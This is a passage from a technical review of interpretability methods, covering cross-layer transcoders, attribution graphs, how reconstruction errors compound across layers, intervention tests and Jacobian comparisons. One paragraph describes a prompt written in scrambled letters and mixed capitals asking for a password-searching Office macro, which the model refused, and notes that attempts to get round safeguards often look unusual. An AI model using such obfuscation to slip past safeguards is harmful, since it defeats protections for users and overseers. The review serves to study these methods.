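Here $y^\ell$ is the real output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$ and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the CLT's reconstruction. The local replacement model adds each $\epsilon^\ell$ back as a constant. It also freezes the normalisation denominators and the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from the others.

On this prompt, every activation and output score now equals the original's. This match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because any substitute would match once the constants are added. Even if all of a CLT's features were inactive, the constants would supply the whole MLP output. The researchers compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

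The construction is useful because, with attention and normalisation frozen, a feature's input is exactly the sum of what earlier features, tokens and error constants contribute. For example, an input of 5 might consist of 3 from one feature, 1.5 from another and 0.5 from an error constant.

Freezing attention also means that an attribution graph doesn't show why the model attended to a particular word. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model drew information from that word, which is probably that it also followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Such a graph can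 omit the most interesting step even when all its links are right.

The graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model makes up an answer, part of the explanation is why the "can't answer" features were inactive.

### Where tracing stops

In an attribution graph, each error constant becomes an error node. It can influence later features, but it has no incoming links and no descriptive label. When researchers trace an output back toward the prompt, any path that reaches an error node ends there.

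In one example, a user asked in scrambled letters and mixed capitals for an Office macro that searches for passwords, and the model refused. Features related to refusal were active at the start of its reply, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the CLT did badly because the prompt was so unlike typical text. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look unusual, so this weakness affects some of the cases people most want to understand.

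### Two scores for an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of errors. For both, they take the absolute value of every link and rescale the links into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its links, and a node's influence is the total strength of all paths from it to the output.

- The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features and tokens, with more weight on nodes that have more influence.
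- The replacement score is the share of the output that the graph traces all the way back to tokens in the prompt. The rest begins at error nodes.

Suppose a token feeds feature A, A feeds feature B, and B feeds the output. At each step, 80% of the input comes along the chain and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.80, but the replacement score is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. If the chain had two more such features, completeness would still be 0.80 and the replacement score would fall to 0.33.

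This difference explains how per-layer transcoders and CLTs can be close on one score and far apart on the other:

| | Completeness score | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |

The path length is the number of links between the prompt and the output. The figures in the table are examples rather than averages, with scores from graphs for one prompt and path lengths from graphs for another. Across a larger set of prompts, CLTs also had shorter paths and clearly better scores.

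The simple chain predicts the replacement scores well. With the completeness scores and path lengths from the table, it gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$ and $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$, compared with the measured 0.37 and 0.61. Part of this match must be luck, because the prompts differ and a real graph has many paths of different lengths. But the match suggests that both tools lose about the same amount at each step and differ mainly in the number of steps. By this measure, the unexplained part accumulates as the chain gets longer.

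### Seven Copenhagen features in a row

Many of the extra steps in per-layer graphs are repetitions. In many language models, the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth, so an early layer's output becomes relatively small unless later layers keep amplifying it. Each per-layer transcoder needs its own feature for this amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapses into features at the first layer.

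Collapsing the path makes the graph easier to read and the trace less fragile. With per-layer transcoders, the path would break at any layer whose transcoder had no Copenhagen feature. But a CLT can skip steps that the original network takes, so a higher replacement score doesn't guarantee a more accurate explanation.

Even a graph with short paths is too large to read, because a short prompt can produce millions of links. The researchers therefore remove the nodes and links with the least influence and count what they removed as error. For a prompt that the model completes with an acronym, the graph's completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram of the most interesting groups. They deliberately don't score these diagrams, which often leave out necessary but dull parts such as "this is a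 math problem".

Neither score depends on the labels, so mislabeling a feature would leave both unchanged. The researchers discovered numerous mistakes in their own labels when they studied two-digit addition, where they could plot every feature's activity on all 10,000 possible problems. They had made these mistakes when working only from examples of text. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Those sums do all end in 5, but a general feature for sums ending in 5 would also be active on 17 + 28.

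### Replacing late layers and all layers

Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues tested how the damage depends on which layers they replaced (*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, April 2026). They used CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Its vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as tokens in 12 layers. An extra token, the class token, gathers information from the patches and represents the whole image at the end.

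They replaced more and more MLP blocks, starting from the last, and measured how often the model chose the right class name. In these tests, the substitutes processed all tokens:

| MLP blocks replaced | CIFAR-100, per-layer transcoders | CIFAR-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, per-layer transcoders | ImageNet-100, CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.7% | 61.7% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Last 2 | 61.5% | 61.2% | 80.7% | 80.6% |
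| Last 5 | 61.1% | 62.1% | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| Last 9 | 56.2% | 54.8% | 76.5% | 75.4% |
| All 12 | 53.9% | 51.1% | 70.1% | 68.9% |

On a third set of images, COCO, accuracy fell from 43.1% to 39.1% when a CLT replaced all 12 blocks.

Replacing the layers that the CLT reproduces worst does not reduce accuracy the most. On CIFAR-100, the CLT explained about 86% of the variance around the eighth to tenth layers, compared with at least 96% in the first and last layers. The last five blocks include these poorly reproduced layers, yet replacing all five did not lower accuracy. Replacing the first three blocks as well as the last nine lowered accuracy by another 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 6 points on ImageNet-100, even though the CLT reproduces very early layers almost perfectly.

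This could happen because errors grow as they pass through later substitutes, or because early layers are more sensitive in themselves. Chatzoudis and colleagues always replaced blocks up to the last layer, so their results can't separate these two explanations.

Average reconstruction quality was also a poor predictor of accuracy after full replacement. For a version of the model with smaller patches, two CLTs with different activation functions both explained about 93.7% of the variance on CIFAR-100. Full replacement lowered accuracy by 3.5 points with one and 7.2 points with the other.

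Almost all the loss in accuracy came from the patches. When the CLT processed only the class token, replacing all 12 blocks left accuracy at 61.7% on CIFAR-100 and 80.9% on ImageNet-100. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the class token is robust because its reconstruction draws on features from many layers, so an error in any one layer matters less. A simpler explanation may be that the class token still gathers information from patches that the original blocks have processed.

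CLTs had no clear advantage over per-layer transcoders in this network and did slightly worse when all blocks were replaced. For the patches, each layer's own features account for most of its output, so there may be few repeated steps for a CLT to collapse.

### An image generator

Errors can pass through more layers in an image generator, because it runs the same network several times to turn noise into a picture. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (June 2026) trained substitutes for 32 MLP blocks in FLUX.1[schnell], which generates an image from a text prompt in four runs. The substitutes cover the first 16 layers, each of which has one MLP block for the image and one for the text. The other 41 layers were left unchanged. Over four runs, an error in the first layer can pass through up to 64 layers with substitutes, as well as the unchanged layers.

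The substitutes' normalised errors were between 4% and 30% for the image blocks and between 0.1% and 1.1% for the text blocks. The team ran the model on 512 prompts and compared the final vector from which the generator decodes the image:

| Replacement | Mean cosine with the original | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 blocks in all four runs, errors not added back | 0.784 | 0.479 |
| Local replacement model in the first run only | 0.985 | 0.025 |
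| Local replacement model in the second run only | 0.998 | 0.0031 |
| Local replacement model in the third run only | 1.000 | 0.0005 |
| Local replacement model in the last run only | 1.000 | 0.00008 |

A cosine of 0.784 corresponds to an angle of about 38 degrees. In the ten examples the team shows, the replacement model's images keep the composition, the placement of objects and the style, but differ in textures and small objects. We would need to know the cosine between unrelated images to judge how good 0.784 is.

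The local replacement model should match exactly, so its small differences come from rounding. These differences grow steadily through the 16 layers, and a difference in the first run passes through three more runs, which can amplify it further. Even so, the differences remain too small to change the picture visibly.

The inputs to an MLP block also change from run to run as the noise disappears. Mazur and colleagues therefore gave each transcoder information about which run it was in. Without this information, the error was about twice as large for the text block they tested in layer 6. This helps with the input changes between runs of the original network, but not with the changes that other substitutes cause.

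Each of the team's attribution graphs explains one feature at one position in one run. For image features, earlier features account for 46% of the total in the pruned graph, error nodes for 30% and the network's inputs for 12%. Thresholds and pruning removed most of the remainder. For text features, earlier features account for 84%. Some of the error nodes' share comes from branches that the team didn't have the computing budget to trace.

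### A chess network with readable attention

These replacements all leave attention in its original form. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse substitutes for both the attention and the MLP blocks of a 15-layer version of Leela Chess Zero. This network treats the board's 64 squares as tokens and plays at grandmaster level even without searching through future moves.

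The attention substitute consists of many small features, each of which moves a single number between squares. The activation of one such feature at square $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w \cdot x_j)$$

where $x_j$ is the activity at square $j$, $w$ extracts one number from it, and $A_{ij}$ is how much square $i$ attends to square $j$. Each term in the sum shows how much one square contributed. In one position, for example, three features carry the information that the bishop on d3 controls h7. The attention weights $A_{ij}$ still come from learned calculations that have no labels of their own, so this explains where information came from better than why the network looked there.

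Each layer has 16,384 features of each kind, with 30 active per square. In every layer, the length of the error was less than 30% of the length of the real output, and the substitutes explained more than 60% of the variance. The attention substitutes in the middle layers explained the least variance. The relative error can look better than the explained variance because it includes the constant part of the output, which is easy to reproduce.

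These figures are for single blocks and don't measure how well the network would play if substitutes replaced every block at once. To find the links, Lin and colleagues changed one feature's contribution in the original network and let the rest of the network run normally. Reconstruction errors therefore don't build up from one substitute to the next during this search, so the method can't measure how much they would if all the substitutes ran together.

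Chess allows stricter tests of labels, because a program can check whether a rule holds on a given board. A first-layer feature labelled "opponent's knight" was active on opposing knights and nowhere else. A last-layer feature was labelled as marking the square where the network's preferred move starts. The label was right for 88% of the feature's activations, but the feature was active on only 1.7% of such squares. Lin and colleagues attribute low figures like this to labels that are broader than the features. They selected these features as examples, so the contrast doesn't show that labels generally get worse with depth.

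### One text for 24 layers

A more radical approach is to skip the layers in between and describe their combined effect. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes a natural language transcoder, which adapts Anthropic's natural language autoencoders. It works with the difference between the residual stream before the first layer and after the last:

$$\Delta = x_{\text{after layer 24}} - x_{\text{before layer 1}}$$

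As in those autoencoders, one language model turns the vector into a short text, and a second reconstructs the vector from the text alone. Hao tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model with 24 layers.

The two models first learned from descriptions by another language model. That model received the original text and the most likely tokens before and after the 24 layers, and described what the network had strengthened or suppressed. During further training, which rewarded accurate reconstruction, the share of variance explained on 5,000 new examples rose from 12% to 50%. The reconstruction led to the same top prediction as the original in 29.5% of cases, up from 11.9%. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 50%, because the models and test texts differ.

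The texts were often wrong. Hao checked 100 of them for whether the predicted continuation was plausible in context and whether the claims about promoted and suppressed tokens were correct. Forty-eight texts passed the first check, 48 passed the second, and only 20 passed both. About 23 would pass both if the two were unrelated, so being right about the tokens did not make a text more likely to be right about the continuation. The method did best when few continuations were possible, as with "of" after "ranks". It often predicted correctly that a date or a name came next but gave the wrong one. It also sometimes described a token as promoted because that token was among the final top predictions, even though the layers had lowered its score.

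This method uses one label for all 24 layers, so mistakes can't pass from one layer's label to the next. But $\Delta$ is the sum of everything the layers added, and different computations can have the same sum. Two layers that add 3 and 2 produce the same total as two that add 1 and 4. Even a label that allowed perfect reconstruction of $\Delta$ would not show which steps the network took. If the label names the wrong person, a researcher has no intermediate feature to inspect and no link to test, and so can't find out at which layer the label went wrong.

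## Checking the chain by intervening on the network

A substitute model can reproduce a network's activations without computing them in the same way. A local replacement model matches every activation on the prompt it was built for, but only because researchers add its errors back as constants. To test whether its links also exist in the original network, researchers have to make the same change inside both models and compare the effects.

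### Right numbers from wrong links

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, gives a small example of a substitute with the wrong links. The network takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each output depends only on its own input. When Olah trained a transcoder on random lists, it learned almost exactly these two features for each position. Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same list, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, and the transcoder learned an additional feature that responds to $p$ and writes the answer for all three positions at once. Training favours this because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three. The effect grew with the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

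Suppose this feature is $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and it alone supplies the first three outputs. On $p$, the network and the substitute both give (1, 1, 1). If $x_1$ drops to 0.5, the network gives (0.5, 1, 1) but the substitute gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Anyone who relied on the substitute's links would wrongly believe that the network's second output depends on the first input.

Olah points out that a transcoder can't go arbitrarily far wrong, because it has to predict one real layer's output in a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every operation would probably be the same program. A CLT is less constrained, because a feature that reads from layer 3, for example, can supply part of layer 12's output, which the network may have computed in several steps.

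### The same change in both models

Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the local replacement model predicts the effects of a change in their 18-layer model:

1. Run the network and the local replacement model on the same prompt, with the same frozen attention patterns. Their activations agree exactly.
2. Make the same change in both at one token.
3. At each later layer, subtract the original activations from the new ones. This gives the real effect $\Delta$ and the predicted effect $\hat\Delta$.
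4. Compare the two by their cosine, which depends only on direction, and by the normalised squared error $\lVert \hat\Delta - \Delta \rVert^2 / \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$, which also depends on size.

They tried three kinds of change: adding a random direction, adding a feature's encoder vector, and altering an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic. The network may hardly use a random direction, while the encoder vectors are the directions to which the replacement model is most sensitive.

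One layer after the change, the cosine was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Across layers and kinds of change, the cosine after one layer was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. The discrepancies compounded over more layers. The predicted direction gradually became less accurate, but the predicted size became very inaccurate.

The squared error can become very large even if the direction stays the same. With a cosine of 0.8, it depends on the length of the predicted effect as follows:

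| Predicted length ÷ real length | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 18 |

An error of 0.4 is close to 0.36, the lowest possible at this cosine. So one layer after the change, most of the error is probably in the direction, and the size only becomes a serious problem later.

Even the result after one layer may be less good than it looks. If the researchers compared residual streams, part of the similarity is automatic, because both models copy the change forward whatever their MLP blocks or substitutes do. Suppose the change has length 2 and the real MLP block responds by adding a perpendicular vector of length 1. If the substitute instead adds a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to both, its response is completely wrong, yet the cosine is 0.8 and the normalized squared error is 0.4. A substitute that didn't respond at all would score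 better, with a cosine of 0.89 and an error of 0.2. These lengths are invented, so the example doesn't show that the CLT's responses were wrong, but the measured figures are hard to interpret without a baseline that only copies the change forward.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the real network, a large change increases the number that normalisation divides by, which reduces the change's effect. Suppose the residual stream has length 3 and a perpendicular change of length 4 increases it to 5. The real network divides the change by 5, which gives 0.8, while the local replacement model still divides by 3, which gives 1.33. If the model overstated an effect by 10% at every layer, the effect would be 2.6 times its true size after ten layers.

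In this test, larger CLTs reproduced the network's activations better but did not predict the effects of interventions better. Their predictions of direction seemed to get slightly worse, and their errors in size grew faster.

Per-layer transcoders predicted directions about as well as CLTs. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest models it accumulated slightly faster over the following layers. Squared error depends on the size of the change, so for this comparison the researchers scaled each change to disturb the next layer by a constant proportion. They suggest that CLTs may accumulate error more slowly because their features can skip layers, so an effect passes through fewer substitutes.

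### Predicting which effects are large

Attribution graphs do better at predicting which features matter most. In graphs for 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off one feature at a time and measured how much each later feature's activation changed. They compared these changes with the graph's influence scores, which add up the strengths of all paths between two features. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.72. Few pairs had a high influence score but no real effect, or the reverse.

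The team also measured how much switching off each feature changed the model's output probabilities. The feature's influence along all paths predicted this change best, followed by its direct links to the output, then its activation. The longer paths in a graph therefore contain information about the real network.

This result is compatible with the compounding errors because a ranking doesn't measure the size of effects. Suppose switching off a feature reduces three later features by 40%, 20% and 5%, and their influence scores are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02. The scores rank the reductions perfectly but don't show how large they are. The comparison also left out whether each effect was positive or negative, and the correlation combines pairs of features at many distances. A graph could rank nearby effects very well and distant ones poorly and still reach 0.72.

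### What successful case studies test

The case studies look more favourable than the layer-by-layer measurements. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", as well as a shortcut from "Dallas" to the answer.

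Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for "say a capital". Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features but hardly affected those for "Texas". The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so this is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step.

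In another case, Haiku wrote a couplet whose lines ended in "grab it" and "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed these features and activated one for "green" at different tokens. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break, as the graph predicted.

These tests demand much less precision than the comparison of whole activation vectors. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge several reasons:

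- They usually change a whole group of related features at once, so the test can succeed even if the graph is wrong about individual features.
- They mostly check whether an effect goes in the predicted direction. An effect that is ten times too small still passes.
- They try the change over different ranges of layers and report the range with the largest effect.

They also often need strong interventions. They typically set a feature to the negative of its original value, or to a negative multiple of it, rather than to zero. In the acronym example, setting the feature for an "A" in the second position to the negative of its original value had little effect on "DAG". They needed five times that strength to see an effect. One likely reason is that the group for "A" had only one feature, while the group for "D" had six. Lindsey and colleagues also needed stronger interventions for some swaps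 that replaced Texas with a place that isn't a US state.

Some links in the chain are almost guaranteed to pass an intervention test. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word. To suppress A, Lindsey and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them at those values. Because the attention patterns are frozen, A's output reaches B through fixed weights, so B's activation is almost certain to fall. If the range ends at the layer where B reads its input, the fall is certain. Only the effects on C and on the word test the graph, so they give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

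Even a successful test of the output may not confirm a detailed explanation. When Haiku calculated 36 + 59, the graph correctly predicted that suppressing the features for a number's last digit would change the last digit of the answer and leave its rough size unchanged, but it didn't predict which digit would appear. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given a final digit of 2, from 6 plus 6, but the answer was 91.

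Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. But they chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects, which makes it harder to adjust an explanation to fit the results. The examples show that a chain of several links can correctly describe part of what a large model does, but not how often such chains are correct.

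### Two steps turned into one

A CLT can also omit an intermediate step even though its reconstruction is perfect. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates this with a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Its four inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and it has to determine whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

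$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1) \end{aligned}$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The values $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with up to 32 features at each layer. It reproduced both layers perfectly, but under enough sparsity pressure it used no second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each activated for one of the four inputs whose answer is 1, and wrote the answer directly to the second layer. Per-layer transcoders kept the second step, and their second-layer features took only the intermediate values as input.

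A simplified version of the CLT's solution shows what goes wrong. One of its four features could be $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$, which is 1 only when $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are −1. The other three have the same form with different signs, and the four add up to the answer.

| Situation | Network's answer | One-step version's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $a=1,\ b=-1,\ c=1,\ d=-1$ | 1 | 1 |
| The same input, with $e$ forced to 0 | 0 | 1 |
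| $a=2,\ b=-1,\ c=1,\ d=1$ | 1 | 0 |

The two versions agree on all 16 training inputs but disagree when someone changes an intermediate value or uses an input outside the training set. People usually want to know a network's mechanism in order to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and a substitute with perfect reconstruction can still get those predictions wrong.

The CLT's sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. The penalty on a feature depends on its activation and on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$. Four separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 4. The penalty also levels off for large values, so additional writing increases it even less. Once a first-layer feature is active, using it to write to later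 layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

The researchers propose adding up the lengths separately for each layer, which would remove this discount. In an informal test on Qwen 3 models, this made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would rule out the longest shortcuts and reduce the compute needed for training.

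The evidence from real language models is weaker because nobody knows their true mechanisms. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained per-layer transcoders had roughly equal numbers in every layer. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT features' contribution to the top output came from the first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily with depth.

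CLTs that skip steps would produce both patterns, but so would CLTs that work as intended. When a CLT merges several layers' Copenhagen features into one early feature, it attributes the computation to the early layers even though no real step is missing. To distinguish the two cases, researchers can block what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should mostly persist if the layers only reinforce the same feature, but break down if the later layer computes something new from the earlier one's result.

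The most specific example is a passage from the MIT licence, a widely used software licence that Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph shows general features for lists of present-tense verbs combining with features for forms of "sell". The CLT graph links the answer almost directly to features for individual tokens, which suggests that the model looks up a memorised text.

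The verb features also activate on other text. They were active at the expected positions in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs, and in none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The model can therefore use these directions. The researchers found no counterpart to them in the CLT graph, but they accept that the CLT might be right about this passage and that the per-layer transcoders might have added steps the model doesn't need.

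CLTs don't always skip intermediate steps. The CLT for Haiku kept "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin", and the California swap confirmed that this step affects the answer. No one knows how often CLTs skip such steps in large models.

### Comparing derivatives layer by layer

Researchers can also compare how a single layer and its substitute respond to very small changes, rather than following a change through many layers. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how fast each output changes with each input. In Olah's example, the network's Jacobian on the repeated list has nonzero entries only where an output is paired with its corresponding input. The transcoder's Jacobian has other nonzero entries as well, because its feature links all three positions. The Jacobians can therefore differ even where the outputs are identical.

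Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured this difference in language models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Their score is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers.

At layer 22 of the 34-layer model Gemma 3 4B, a transcoder scored only about 0.3. Some of its features were close copies of single MLP neurons, with similar read and write directions. These features alone scored about as high as the whole transcoder, while the rest scored about 0.05. At other layers, too, the neuron-like features accounted for almost all of the match.

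The simple substitute used for comparison keeps only the most active neurons and sets the rest to zero. Without any training, it matched the Jacobians of late layers at least as well as the transcoder did. With a trained correction to its output, it also reproduced the model's output probabilities more accurately than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The comparison of output probabilities somewhat favours the substitute, because its correction was trained partly on those probabilities and standard transcoders aren't.

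Features that don't resemble neurons also depend more on the random weights at the start of training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in these weights, each with about 256,000 features. About 20,400 features in one had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of these were neuron-like. If a link disappears when someone retrains the transcoder, it's doubtful that the link belongs to the network.

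A low alignment score is less of a problem than it may seem, however. An MLP block's Jacobian is a sum of contributions from its neurons, so any substitute made of neurons has an advantage on this score. Olah also argues that a perfect match may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian includes responses related to those other features, which an explanation of the first feature should leave out. Transcoders can also represent specific things that single neurons miss. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase about 76% of the time, while single neurons almost never achieved this.

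Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians one layer at a time and did not test larger interventions, so their results don't show how errors accumulate. But the response of several layers to a small change is the product of their Jacobians, combined with the direct copies in the residual stream. In addition to frozen normalisation, poor matches at single layers are therefore a plausible source of the growing errors that Ameisen and colleagues found.

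Olah trained a transcoder to match the Jacobian as well as the output. In the absolute-value example, this removed the false feature, though some of the correct features remained slightly distorted. Calculating the full Jacobian would take a lot of computation for a large model, but training can instead compare how the two layers respond to random directions. The method would help with errors in a single layer, but a CLT that skips steps would need a test that covers all the layers it skips.

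### What a shorter chain gains and risks

The shorter paths in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) make its graphs easier to read and trace, and may slightly slow the growth of error. But the CLT may leave out something the network does. In the per-layer transcoder graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the repeated Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. If the real network also works this way, the CLT's shorter explanation is wrong about how the answer develops.

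A skipped step is also harder to notice than a missing feature, because a missing feature leaves an error node in the graph, while a shortcut that reproduces the output does not. Comparing the CLT's graph with a per-layer graph for the same prompt can suggest that a step is missing, but only intervening on that step in the original network can show whether the network uses it.

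## Measurements that would tell accumulation from preservation

Most experiments on long chains vary more than the chain's length. A longer chain also reaches deeper layers, which may be harder to describe, and relies on more SAEs or transcoders, some of which may be worse than others. To learn whether errors accumulate, researchers need to vary the number of links while keeping every link equally good.

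### What each outcome predicts

Suppose each link adds an error of 5%, and a direct description, made in a single step, also has an error of 5% at any distance. The error of a composed description then depends on what happens to the errors it inherits:

| What happens to an inherited error | Composed error after 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 links | Gap between composed and direct | Largest error with fresh labels every five layers |
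|---|---|---|---|
| It disappears at the next layer | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5% | none | 5% |
| It shrinks by a fifth at every layer | 5, 9, 17, 22, 25% | levels off | 17% |
| It stays the same size | 5, 10, 25, 50, 100% | grows steadily | 25% |
| It grows by a fifth at every layer | 5, 11, 37, 130, 930% | grows faster and faster | 37% |
| One wrong link makes all later labels wrong | 5, 10, 23, 40, 64% | grows, then slows down | 23% |

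The first four rows apply to numerical errors, which are measured relative to the size of the real activity and so can exceed 100%. For these errors, restarting from the network's real activations corresponds to using a fresh label. The last row applies to labels, which are either right or wrong.

After two links, four of the five outcomes give an error between 9% and 11%. Separating 9% from 11% by two standard errors would take about 1,800 right-or-wrong judgements for each, so a study of neighbouring layers can reveal little about accumulation. After ten links, 100 judgements for each would be enough to separate 22% from 40%.

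A curve that levels off may mean that errors are fading, or that the labels have become so bad that they can't get worse. To tell which, researchers have to know how well meaningless labels would score.

The gap in accuracy between composed and direct descriptions is more informative than the curve alone, because layers that are hard to describe reduce the accuracy of both. In the matching experiment by Balagansky and colleagues, the gap widened with distance, as expected if errors accumulate, though only for labels copied from one feature to another. Another check is to add fresh labels along the chain. If accuracy recovers at every fresh label and declines in between, the chain is causing the loss. If a fresh label at layer 20 is as inaccurate as an inherited one, the problem is in the labelling method or the features themselves.

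### Forecasting activity from labels alone

Numerical tests of a replacement model don't involve the labels, so a semantic test has to use the words to predict something.

The nearest published test is *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), which replaces an MLP block with a transcoder, then replaces the transcoder's encoder with a language model. The language model reads a passage and a feature's label and predicts how active the feature is. The transcoder's decoder converts these predictions into an output for the rest of the network. With perfect labels and a perfect transcoder, the network would behave as before, but the results suggest that labels need more detail to do substantially better than zero ablation, in which the replaced part contributes nothing.

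That is a poor result for a single link, and it makes longer chains hard to study. If labels already do about as badly as no labels at the first link, little accuracy can be lost at later links, and the error curve will look flat. A study of accumulation therefore has to start with labels that work over one link. The language model in this test is also given the passage, so it can partly infer a feature's activity from the text.

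A stronger test would withhold the passage and cover many layers. The following design is a proposal:

1. Choose a starting layer and some passages that nobody used to write the labels.
2. Give a language model the labels of the features that are active at each token, together with the links to the next layer in words, such as "'Texas' raises 'say Austin'".
3. Have it forecast which features in the next layer are active. Use these forecasts, without any correction from the real activity, as the starting point for the layer after that.
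4. Compare the forecasts with the network's real activity 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 layers later.

Two other predictors would make the scores interpretable. One receives the true activations at the starting layer, which shows how much of the later activity anyone could predict from there. The other receives the same links, but with the labels shuffled among the features. It can still exploit the pattern of connections, but the words no longer help. If $A$ is a predictor's accuracy after $n$ links, the share of the predictable activity that the labels capture is

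$$S(n) = \frac{A_{\text{labels}}(n) - A_{\text{shuffled}}(n)}{A_{\text{true}}(n) - A_{\text{shuffled}}(n)}$$

Suppose the accuracies after one link are 0.90 with labels, 0.95 with true activations and 0.60 with shuffled labels. The labels capture 0.30 of a possible 0.35 gain over shuffled labels, or 86%. If the accuracies after ten links are 0.75, 0.80 and 0.60, the labels capture 75%. Accuracy with labels has fallen by 15 points, but accuracy with true activations has fallen by the same amount, so the labels don't cause most of the fall.

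Features that persist through the residual stream could inflate these scores. A forecaster who always answers "the same as in the last layer" may do well without understanding any link, so researchers should score newly computed features separately. They could also test causal meaning by changing one label at the start, for example from "Texas" to "California", and comparing the new forecast with what the network does when they swap the corresponding features.

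### Separating the number of links from depth

Researchers can vary the number of links without changing the layers they cover. An account of what happens between layers 10 and 30 can use 20 links of one layer each, 10 links of two layers each, or one link across all 20 layers. All three accounts begin and end at the same layers, so a final layer that is hard to describe affects them equally. Researchers can also do the opposite, keeping the number of links at five and moving them from the first layers to the last.

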